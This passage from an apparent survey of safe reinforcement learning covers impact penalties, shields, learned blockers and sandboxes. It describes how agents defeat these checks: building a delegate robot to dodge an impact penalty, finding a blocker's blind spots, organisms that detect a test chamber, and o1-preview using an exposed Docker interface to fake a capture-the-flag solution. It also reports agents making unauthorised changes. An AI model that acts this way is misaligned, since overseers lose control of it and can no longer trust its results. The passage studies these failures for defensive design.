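Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed a different comparison, the *stepwise inaction baseline*. At each step, the designer compares the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing on that step only. In the example, the agent loses 1 point for lifting the vase at step 3. From step 4 the vase is on the floor whether or not the agent acts, so standing still brings no penalty and the agent ends with 49 points. Putting the vase back would bring a further penalty. In the 2018 experiments, agents left the vase intact under every penalty that used this baseline. *Autonomous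 Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also uses it.

However, a one-step comparison misses delayed harm. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, doing nothing on that step would not have saved it. The usual fix is to simulate what happens after the action and after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both cases, and compare the two futures. This requires a good model of the environment.

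This repair also has a gap, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with an example. An agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts this, so the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. It gets no credit for closing the door behind it, because by then the broken vase is part of the default future. If the measure penalises every change, the agent is penalised again for closing the door, since doing so produces a future that differs from the default.

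For this reason they recommend returning to a baseline that runs from the start of the episode, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. This also restores its reason to break the rescued vase, unless the designer keeps rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays completed. Lindner and colleagues object that these continuing rewards could encourage the agent to resist being switched off, and that many tasks have no clear moment of completion. They would like a baseline that lets an agent undo the means to its task, such as the open door, but not the goal, such as the intact vase, and they concluded that nobody had one.

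Doing nothing can also be a bad default. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. Measured against that default, an agent at the wheel isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats, because the crash would have ruined them anyway.

### Measuring what the agent could still do

The deviation measure has to separate small changes from large ones. An early approach asked only whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. That treats breaking one vase and breaking a hundred alike, since neither is reversible. The 2018 alternative, *relative reachability*, asks how many states the agent can no longer reach:

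d = average over all states y of max(R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0)

Here R(x; y) ranges from 0, if the agent can't get from x to y, to 1, and it can be lower for states that take longer to reach. Suppose a room has 100 arrangements, all reachable from the baseline. Pushing a box into a corner leaves 40 of them reachable, and pushing it aside leaves 90. If we ignore travel time, the penalties are 0.6 and 0.1. In the gridworld version of this problem, agents using the older measure pushed the box into the corner, and agents using relative reachability pushed it aside.

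*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most that the agent could go on to earn under it after taking action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − β × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent waits, and shoving a crate into a corner would cut them to 9 and 2. The combined loss is 9 out of 20, so the penalty is 9/20 of β, or about 0.3 points at the default β of 0.67. Completing the task earns 1 point. The agent doesn't know what the crate is for. The penalty is based on the assumption that an action that spoils many arbitrary goals probably spoils the designer's real one as well.

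The formula also penalises gains in ability. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with one hidden side effect. With a perfect simulator, AUP avoided all five. Without the simulator, it disabled the off switch, because that effect took two steps to show. The version with an inaction baseline rescued the vase but then put it back on the belt, and the version with a starting-state baseline stopped a passing pallet. Relative reachability, in its original form, failed the vase and off-switch tests, but Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five with their baseline and a penalty on gains. The results therefore support those two design choices more than they support measuring effects on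 goals instead of states.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) ran a larger test in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life that Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced in *SafeLife 1.0*. Patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules, so the effects of one careless move can spread. The researchers counted damage to green cells, which the reward ignored. They used a single auxiliary function that a small network produced from random exploration. The table compares AUP with PPO, the standard algorithm from the Safety Gym experiments, trained without a penalty.

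| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

These reductions are real, but much damage remains, and the researchers tested the agents on the levels they had trained on. Using four or eight auxiliary functions instead of one made the results worse, which surprised Turner and colleagues. When they raised β far enough, the agent stopped moving.

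A penalty on change can also lead an agent to choose a more harmful change. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. If one process releases ten tonnes of oxygen and another releases one tonne of poison for the same output, the agent chooses the one that releases poison. The designer could weight the waste by toxicity, but that again requires someone to list the harms.

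### A second robot

AUP discourages an agent from gaining power, but it measures only that agent's power. Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, argues that a capable agent could avoid the penalty by building another agent. In his gridworld, a robot earns its reward by reaching a blue button. A red button supplies the auxiliary goal, so under the stepwise baseline the robot is penalized whenever its ability to reach the red button changes. Parts for a second robot lie nearby.

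1. The penalty depends on how well the first robot could pursue the red button if it switched to that goal now.
2. The first robot can build the second without changing this. It programs the second robot to stay still for two turns and then do whatever serves the blue-button goal. During those two turns the second robot can't help or hinder a walk to the red button, so switching it on costs nothing.
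3. An agent that does nothing pays no penalty under this baseline, because its action and the comparison are identical.
4. The first robot therefore stops acting for good. Two turns later the second robot is free to do anything, and nobody pays.

Simulating further ahead only partly solves the problem. The first robot can program the second to behave only while the first acts as the simulation assumes. If the simulation has the first robot walking to the red button while the real one sits still, the second robot can tell the difference and is free to stop behaving. If the simulation also has the first robot sitting still, the second can't tell, and Armstrong grants that it never becomes completely free. The simulations in the five-gridworld experiment also had the agent doing nothing.

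The inaction baseline works better. Suppose the short route to the blue button passes close to the red one. The first robot would be penalized for taking it, because it would gain power over the red button. The second robot can take that route without penalty while the first stays at home, but it can't press the red button without a penalty, since that would change what the first robot could achieve. The limit has weakened from "do not gain the power to press the red button" to "do not press the red button". A penalty on losses of power still works, because if the first robot gives its legs to the second, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized.

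A designer can also measure changes in the world, whoever causes them, instead of the agent's abilities. The table shows where the exploit works.

| What the penalty measures | Stepwise baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's gains in power | Works | Mostly works |
| The agent's losses of power | Works | Fails |
| Changes in the world itself | Works | Fails |

Armstrong doubts that anyone can define a second agent well enough to make the obvious fix, which is to count the second robot's power as the first robot's. A boulder rolling past the red button can't turn towards it, and neither can a robot programmed to go straight, so it is hard to say why one should count as an agent and the other shouldn't. The exploit does require the first robot to give up some control. If it could still order the second robot to the red button, that would count as the first robot's own power.

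The problem can also arise with a single robot. A penalty on what an agent could do shrinks whenever the agent restricts its own options. A robot that locks its steering can drive straight past the red button without incurring the penalty, because it can no longer turn.

This whole example is constructed, and Armstrong trained no agents. The earlier gridworld experiments could not have revealed the exploit because the gridworlds contained no parts to build with. The exploit also requires an agent that understands how its penalty works and can plan around it, which the small agents in those experiments could not do.

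### Side effects in language-model agents

Recent work on language models mostly measures side effects and seldom penalises them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Each task listed the changes the user had authorised, instead of the usual list of forbidden ones, and any other change counted as a side effect, apart from minor bookkeeping. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of those that achieved the user's goal. Many of these changes were guesses about ambiguous requests, such as forwarding one of two emails with the same subject. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

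Coding agents do similar things. In one test case in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), three of four agents deleted an old settings file, although the request was not malicious. *SNARE* (2026) found out-of-scope actions in 19.51% of 10,000 harmless coding tasks. This overstates the rate in ordinary use, because the test deliberately steered each agent towards the scenarios in which it most often acted out of scope. The rate differed nearly twelvefold between the best and worst combinations of agent and model.

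These agents had no side-effect penalty, so the benchmarks can't show whether a language model would learn to offset or delegate. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty to language-model agents, replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker overseers.

Simpler remedies have had mixed results. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but their task completion rates fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) tried training small models on examples of tool calls to avoid. This worked no better than training on good examples alone, and none of the models learned to ask which contact the user meant when a request left this unclear.

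## Shields computed from a model or learned from people

A shield blocks an unsafe action no matter how much reward the action would earn, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty on side effects. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* how to compute a shield from a written rule and a model of the environment. Designers who can't write the rule or the model can instead train a shield to imitate a person who watches the agent and steps in.

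### From a rule to a list of allowed actions

Imagine a warehouse floor of 25 squares:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | | | | |
| B | start | | ramp | | dock |
| C | | | ramp | | |
| D | | | stairwell | | |
| E | | | | | |

At each step the robot moves to a neighbouring square or waits. It loses one point for each move and none for waiting. Reaching the dock earns 20 points and ends the episode. A robot on the steep ramp slides one square down the table whatever it does. If it enters B3, it slides to C3 and then falls into the stairwell. The safety rule is never to enter the stairwell.

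To compute a shield, the designer first turns the rule into an *automaton*, a simple machine that reads what happens at each step and moves between a fixed set of states. If the agent breaks the rule, the automaton enters an error state. The stairwell rule needs only one other state, but rules about time need more. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a water tank's valve must keep its position for three seconds after every switch, so the automaton has to count the time since the last switch. The method handles any rule whose violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "Reach the dock eventually" is not such a rule, because no finite delay proves that the robot will never get there.

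The next part is the *abstraction*, a simplified model that lists what the shield might observe after each action. It can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule. For the warehouse floor, it needs the map and the behaviour of the ramp, but not the rewards or the battery. It also doesn't need to include how likely each observation is.

The designer then combines the automaton and the abstraction into a two-player game. One player, the environment, picks any next observation the abstraction permits, and the other picks the agent's action. The second player wins if the automaton never enters its error state. For the water tank, this game has 602 states.

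Solving the game means finding the *winning region*, the set of states from which the agent's side can stay safe forever whatever the environment does. The algorithm starts with all the safe states and removes any state in which no action is certain to keep the game inside the set. It repeats this until nothing changes. On the warehouse floor, it starts with 24 squares, all except the stairwell. It removes C3, because a robot there slides into the stairwell, and then B3, because a robot there slides to C3. The other 22 squares stay, because a robot on any of them can wait.

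In each state, the shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the agent in the winning region. Here it blocks the eight moves that lead onto the ramp or into the stairwell from a neighbouring square. Moving from B2 to B3 breaks no rule at the time, but it makes the fall two steps later inevitable. The water-tank shield also accounts for later steps. It blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres, and the level must stay below 100.

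### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the action it chose and replace it if it is unsafe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) note in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that the first kind requires a learning algorithm that can work with a restricted list, while the second works with any algorithm.

When a shield replaces an action, the designer can punish the agent for the rejected action or credit that action with the reward the replacement earned. Credit gives the agent no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, so its final policy may try to drive onto the ramp every time it passes. Punishment discourages this but doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop, and algorithms differ in how they respond to overrides. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield running after training in both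 cases.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr, Junges and colleagues trained agents behind a shield, then gradually switched it off. The agents kept their better performance. The researchers recommend this approach when a violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on two gridworlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari submarine game Seaquest. The shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones and usually learned faster. The unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed.

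### The guarantee and its condition

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent can break the rule only if the environment has already done something that the abstraction ruled out. So if the abstraction is correct, the agent keeps to the rule during and after training, whichever learning algorithm it uses. They also prove that the shield never blocks more than it has to, given what the abstraction permits. These guarantees are stronger than any available for cost functions. They make the enforced limit match the stated one, but they don't address harms that the stated rule leaves out.

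Carr and colleagues explain how accurate the model has to be. For a rule that only forbids things, the model must include every transition that can really happen. Extra transitions make the shield more cautious than necessary, but a missing one can void the guarantee.

Suppose a packer has set up her bench at A3 since the designer drew the map. The designer adds a rule against running into people, but the abstraction still shows A3 as an empty square. With the ramp blocked, the robot can reach the dock along row A in six moves, for 14 points, or along row E in ten moves, for 10 points. The shield allows both routes, so training will settle on row A and the robot will hit the packer on every trip.

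Alshiekh and colleagues could not have shown this in their experiments, because they computed their gridworld shields from exact models. Pranger and Könighofer still describe building a faithful model as "a formidable challenge", even though their software now handles most of the other work. For gridworlds, they generate the model automatically from the environment's own definition, which keeps the two in agreement but helps only where the environment is a program.

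A wrong abstraction can also make a shield block too much. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this problem by computing a new shield from a repaired specification when the old assumptions fail. It treats the fixed abstraction as a key limitation of existing shields.

### Harm beyond the lookahead

Solving the whole game can be impossible when the environment is large or nobody has a model of it. A common substitute is to check only a fixed number of steps ahead. On the warehouse floor, a shield with a two-step lookahead blocks moves onto C3, because the robot would fall on the second step, but allows the move onto B3, because the fall comes on the third. Once the robot is on B3, every action leads to the stairwell, so there is no safe action left for the shield to allow.

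An agent needs an incentive to exploit this, such as a higher score. If a parcel on B3 earns 30 points, a robot that makes two moves, takes the parcel and falls down the stairs ends with 28 points, while a robot that goes safely to the dock ends with 14. Training behind the two-step shield therefore favours taking the parcel and falling.

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 Atari games and found that all the trained agents they tested violated 24 of them. They also built a lookahead shield, which runs the game's emulator forward before each action and rules out actions that have no safe continuation within the lookahead. With a lookahead of five steps and no further training, two of the agents fully satisfied the properties whose violations result from very recent actions, such as not overheating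 the gun in Assault.

The same shield can't stop a player in Bowling from missing all the pins, because the bad throw happened hundreds of frames earlier. Looking further ahead quickly takes too much computation. With 18 possible actions, looking five steps ahead can require checking about 1.9 million sequences, and for 100 steps the number of sequences has 126 digits. The shield usually checks far fewer, since the agent's preferred sequence is often safe and the shield can stop there, but the number still grows exponentially.

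He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, replaced the emulator with a model that the agent learns from experience. This allows shielding where no emulator or handmade model exists, but without the formal guarantee.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurements of this gap. Its shield allows an action if the agent could then keep the chance of a violation within the lookahead to 5% or less. In the Crossroads test environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and one that gives more reward but can end in an unsafe state. Each road takes 100 steps. In Gravity, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. The table shows how the trained policies performed with different lookaheads.

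| Lookahead in steps | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In Crossroads, an agent with a shield lookahead of 75 steps or less took the dangerous road and got the same results as an agent with no shield, even though the researchers also penalised it for violations. In Gravity, each increase in lookahead made the agent safer but reduced its reward, which fell to almost nothing at 200 steps.

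### One per cent at a time

Some risk is usually unavoidable, so a shield that allowed only actions certain to be safe would block almost everything. Designers therefore set a risk threshold. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability that the agent eventually breaks the rule if it takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if this risk is below the threshold. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones, since the agent has to do something.

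The weak point is the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on. Suppose a robot gets a large reward for each step it spends scanning parcels at a shelf in B2, where the floor is slippery. Each step of scanning has a 1% chance of sending the robot down the ramp, and leaving is safe. A shield with a 1% threshold allows one more step of scanning, because the robot could leave straight afterwards and the total risk would be 1%. If the robot is still there at the next step, the calculated risk is again 1%, so the shield allows it to keep scanning.

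If each slide is independent of the others, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

So a shield that never allows more than a 1% risk at any step permits a policy that falls down the stairs in about 63% of shifts. A longer lookahead doesn't help, because the calculation already covers the whole future and is wrong only about the agent's later choices. To keep the risk over 100 steps to 1%, the designer would need a threshold of about 0.01% per step, which might block useful work that the robot does only once.

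Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that their shield has this limitation. They gave it no memory to keep the computation manageable, so it doesn't account for the risk the agent has already taken.

A shield with a low threshold can still be a large improvement over no shield. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to reach a goal past slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping in the direction of each tile's tilt. Agents shielded with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

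### Standing still and standing in the way

A robot that waits at B1 forever never enters the stairwell, so the shield allows it. Whether an agent does this depends on the reward. If the dock gives 5 points instead of 20, the six-move trip loses a point overall, and the best policy is to stay put. Waiting is harmless if it only makes a parcel late, but not if B1 is the doorway people use to leave the building.

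The designer can forbid the robot from blocking the doorway for long. In one of the gridworlds that Alshiekh and colleagues built, for example, the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Under a similar rule for the doorway, a robot with a reason to be there could step out for one step after every two steps there, and so block the door two thirds of the time.

Another option is to add the goal to the specification. Carr and colleagues compute shields for rules that require the agent to reach certain states as well as avoid others. These shields keep the agent out of states from which it could no longer reach the goal, but they can't make it go there. The agent will eventually reach the goal if it keeps trying every allowed action from time to time, although Carr and colleagues can't say how soon. But training tends to make a policy less random, and an agent that has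 learned to always wait no longer tries the other actions.

A rule that requires progress usually needs an assumption about the environment. Suppose a forklift shares the floor and charges at A1. If it parked on the dock forever, no robot could deliver anything, so the designer writes the rule "If the forklift keeps returning to its charger, the robot must keep delivering." The robot can satisfy this rule by parking on the charger. The forklift then can't return, so the condition is false and the rule no longer requires any deliveries.

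Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give an example of software finding this solution. Two robots share a maze of six cells, and each has to keep visiting two corners. Both must use the same passage, so the specification for one robot assumes that the other keeps reaching its own corners. Slugs, a program that computes strategies from such specifications, produced a strategy in which the robot waits for the other to leave the passage, moves into one of the other's target corners, and stays there forever. Majumdar and colleagues write that such strategies satisfy "the letter of the specification but not its intent", and that synthesis tools produce them regularly. Slugs found this one by searching for any strategy that met the formula, with no learning involved.

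Majumdar and colleagues require that the other robot always still has some way to meet its assumption. This requirement concerns what the other robot could have done at each point, which a single run doesn't show, so it can't be added to the original formula as another condition. Their algorithm builds in the requirement, and its running time grows with problem size at the same rate as the standard method's. In the maze, it produced a strategy in which the robots take turns.

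The original shield construction also guarantees safety only if the environment matches the shield's abstraction of it. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, any state in which the environment contradicts the abstraction counts as a win for the agent's side, and from then on the shield allows every action. As a hypothetical example, suppose the abstraction says that the robot moves at most one square per step, but the robot learns that being bumped by the forklift sends it two squares at once. After one bump, the shield would let it drive onto the ramp. An agent could do this only where the abstraction is already wrong.

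### Shields that allow for error in the model

Two works from 2026 deal with shields whose designers don't know the environment's probabilities. Estimating these probabilities from the frequencies observed in trials can make a shield too permissive. If the robot scans at B2 for 100 steps and never slides, the estimated risk is zero, and the shield lets it scan there indefinitely. But if the true risk is 1% per step, there is a 37% chance of seeing no slides in 100 steps.

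*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with a range that very probably contains the true value, and computes the shield for the worst values in those ranges. After 100 trials without a slide, a 95% range runs from zero to about 3.6%, so the shield uses 3.6% as the risk of scanning until it has more data.

They also replace the threshold per step with a *violation budget* for the whole run. After each action, the shield calculates how much risk the agent may still take. If the robot starts with a budget of 5% and each scan has a known risk of 1%, the budget falls to about 4.0% after one step, then to 3.1%, 2.1%, 1.1% and 0.1%. The total risk over those five steps is 4.9%, and the robot must then leave because too little budget remains for a sixth. The budget covers the agent's entire future, so it includes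 delayed harm.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, with high confidence, every policy their shield allows meets the safety threshold in the real environment. They tested it on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld with bombs and a Pac-Man game, with between 10 and 20,000 trials of each action in each state. Wherever they could build a shield, it met the threshold. Shields based on simple estimates often missed it with a small or moderate number of trials. In one Pac-Man version, too few trials left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the threshold. With more trials, the reward came close to that of a shield built with full knowledge. They measured safety on only 15 episodes per configuration, over three training runs, so the proof is better evidence than the measurements.

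The proof assumes that the designer has a simulator to sample from and knows either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. If the packer at A3 is missing from the simulator, or the robot's state doesn't record that it has hit her, more trials will not reveal the problem. The budget also doesn't prevent the robot from standing still.

Brorholt and colleagues don't run trials beforehand. Their shield starts out very cautious and loosens as the agent gathers data during training, although the designer must know in advance which transitions are possible. They found that a cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. They therefore let the agent take a random action on 5% of steps, even if the shield would block it, so the shield doesn't fully protect the agent during training.

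With a lookahead of 100 steps, their final policies were unsafe in at most 4.4% of episodes in four of the five environments. Without a shield, the policy for Gravity was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. In the fifth environment, where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, the rate was 8.3%, and a longer lookahead didn't reduce it. The agent had settled early on an imperfect route. Because it had so much data about that route, the shield rated the route safer than unexplored alternatives and kept the agent on it.

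### A shield trained on a person's decisions

All these methods need somebody to write down what is unsafe. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) left that judgement to a person. One of the researchers watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game for 4.5 hours and blocked every action that would have caused a catastrophe. A safe action replaced each blocked one, and the agent lost points for the attempt. The researchers then trained a neural network classifier, the *blocker*, to predict which actions the person would block. It took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, which ran at normal speed. They set it to block doubtful actions, because missing a catastrophe was much worse than a false alarm.

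The researchers chose one catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player's bird. A player can avoid each of these at the last moment, so the person watching needed no skill at the game.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents with oversight had no catastrophes and still played well, while agents without oversight had more than 10,000 in each game. The researchers also tested the Pong blocker on agents it had not been trained on, including one they had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and it stopped every attempt to enter.

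Agents that lost points for catastrophes but were not blocked from causing them did worse. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, yet the catastrophes never stopped. The Pong agent learned to avoid the zone but gradually forgot to do so as training continued, because it no longer experienced the penalty. When the researchers froze the policy and removed its randomness, the agent made no further attempts to enter the zone.

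In Road Runner, the agent could score more by dying, which was the catastrophe the blocker was meant to prevent. A player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level. A learning agent scores more there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. Reinforcement learning agents were already known to find this trick. The first blocker prevented the usual version, and deaths stayed rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the agent found another version, in which it ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues think the blocker missed this because the position looked different from the others in its training data.

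Deaths had also jumped a few times earlier in training, but the agent's reward fell each time, so it didn't benefit from those failures of the blocker. After 16 million frames, deaths and reward rose together, as they would if the agent were exploiting the blocker.

Without oversight, the agent died at a rate of 0.005 per frame, or once every 200 frames. With the first blocker, the rate averaged 0.002, but late in training it rose almost to that of the agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labelling mistakes in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker. The rate fell to 0.0001, or one death every 10,000 frames, so labelling mistakes had caused much of the first blocker's failure. But the agent still died on the first level, and in preliminary experiments it had found different weaknesses in an even earlier blocker.

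### Why a blocker's accuracy doesn't last

Engineers normally test a classifier on examples that resemble its training data. If it misses one case in 1,000, they can expect about the same rate in use, as long as the cases stay similar. They can't expect this of a blocker, because the agent's training changes which cases the blocker receives.

Suppose an agent can gain points by dying in 1,000 equally common ways, and the blocker recognises 999 of them. On a test set drawn from the agent's early behaviour, the blocker catches 99.9% of deaths. As training continues, the blocker stops the agent each time it tries one of the 999, and the agent loses points. When the agent tries the remaining one, it gains points, so training makes that one more likely. Eventually the agent tries only that one, and the blocker misses every attempt even though it hasn't changed. Saunders and colleagues describe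 the agent as performing a random search for *adversarial examples*, inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

A learned blocker can still work. The Pong blocker held up even against an agent that had learned to seek out the catastrophe, presumably because the paddle's position is easy to recognise and leaves few unusual cases for the agent to find, while deaths in Road Runner are more varied.

Blocking an agent also changes the data the person can collect. When the researchers stopped the Space Invaders agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of it, where it lost no points. It rarely went near the other two barriers, and the researchers estimated that someone would have to watch for 70 hours to see enough attempts to shoot them. They solved this by starting some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen.

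One remedy for the changing cases is to bring the person back whenever the agent's behaviour shifts, which Saunders and colleagues suggest but didn't test. The obstacle is the time it takes. They estimate it as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds to check each observation, and the untrained agent tried to enter the forbidden zone about once every 166 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples took about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, its attempts dropped to about one in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same number of examples would take about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms, the researchers estimate at least a year of watching. They therefore suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, while a person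 is there to block them.

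## Sandbox boundaries and tasks that could not be solved inside them

A designer can run an agent in an isolated environment instead of judging its actions. An early failure of this approach involved digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population from evolving faster replication so that he could study a different trait. Whenever a mutant appeared, his system paused, ran the mutant in an isolated test chamber, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while, then started to rise again. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains that the chamber gave every mutant the same inputs, while inputs in the main environment varied. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever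 they received the chamber's inputs.

Ofria then gave the chamber the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose because some organisms ran their speed-up only part of the time. An organism that ran it half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by measuring replication in the main environment and deleting any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

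Although these programs could not reason about the chamber, mutation and selection led them to a detail of its set-up that Ofria had overlooked. A language-model agent can search for such details within a single run.

### A limit made of settings

Language-model agents usually work in *containers*. A container is a group of programs with its own files and its own view of the network, separate from everything else on the machine that runs it, called the *host*. Containers on one host share the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape its container. For this reason, iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* warns that "containers don't contain". A *virtual machine* isolates programs more strongly because it runs its own complete operating system on simulated hardware.

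Docker is a widely used program for running containers. Administrators use its management interface to list the containers on a host, start new ones and read their logs. A program inside a container should not normally have access to this interface, because it gives control over every container on the host.

The model runs on servers outside the sandbox and sends commands for the sandbox to carry out. An agent "escapes" in this sense when its commands take effect outside the sandbox, which is different from copying itself to another machine.

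A cost function scores what the agent did, and a shield computes or predicts whether an action is unsafe. A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, regardless of whether its actions are safe. The agent can send anything over an open network route for any purpose, and even a harmless request fails if the route is closed. Similarly, the fence around the warehouse robot's aisles stops the robot from fetching a first-aid kit but doesn't stop it from driving out through a gate that somebody left open.

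This indifference is useful because nobody has to define harm or decide how bad it is, and the agent has no classifier to fool. But the sandbox then enforces whatever limits its configuration happens to set. In the notation of the first section, *E* includes every route the engineers forgot about, along with the ones they meant to provide.

Engineers also can't remove every route out of a sandbox, because an agent that can't install software or look anything up can't do much work. OpenAI's research sandboxes varied by task. Some had no internet access, some allowed limited browsing, and many let agents install software from an internal package service.

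### The target that failed to start

OpenAI tests its models' hacking ability with *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a contestant attacks a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Finding the flag is supposed to prove that the contestant exploited the weakness. OpenAI (2024) described an unusual run in the September system card (safety test report) for its o1 models.

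o1-preview's task was to attack vulnerable software in a separate container over the network. A bug in OpenAI's testing system prevented that container from starting, so the task was impossible as designed. After failing to connect, the model identified address lookup as a possible cause and scanned the network for the target. It instead found Docker's management interface, which a misconfiguration had left accessible.

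The model used the interface to list the containers on the host and identified the broken target among them. It briefly tried to find out why it had failed. When the model couldn't repair the target, it started a new copy with an instruction to print the flag, and then read the flag in the logs.

OpenAI called this behaviour benign and within the range of system administration and troubleshooting it expects of its models. It also wrote that the run shows key elements of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means. When the goal proved impossible, the model acquired more resources, in this case access to the Docker host, and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way. Both descriptions can be true. An engineer who found the target down might well have restarted it, and the run is interesting partly because this ordinary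 response involved taking control of something the exercise had not provided.

The model reached beyond its own container but did not leave OpenAI's testing infrastructure, though people often retell the run as the story of an AI that escaped. It didn't need to break through anything, because Docker's interface was open. Access to that interface can give a program a great deal of power over the host, but the card describes no use of it except to find the target, try to fix it and get the flag. OpenAI says that its security did not depend on the separation between container and host, or on the virtual machine around them, and that the system stayed secure.

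It was still an exploit in the sense used here. The network settings allowed the route, but the exercise was supposed to measure whether the model could attack the target, and printing the flag from a fresh copy did not measure that. The case is less clear-cut because capture-the-flag contests reward ingenuity. OpenAI notes that most of the solutions o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini found were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen, such as a simple technique that worked in one challenge where the organisers had expected an advanced one. Those shortcuts still went through the target's own software.

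The run is weak evidence of how often models do this. It was one attempt at one of more than a hundred exercises in the test set, and OpenAI doesn't report how many other attempts encountered a broken target or an open interface. The model was also a "pre-mitigation" version, used only for research, which lacked the extra safety training of the released one. OpenAI did observe more generally that better reasoning contributed to more reward hacking on tasks that were underspecified or impossible because of bugs.

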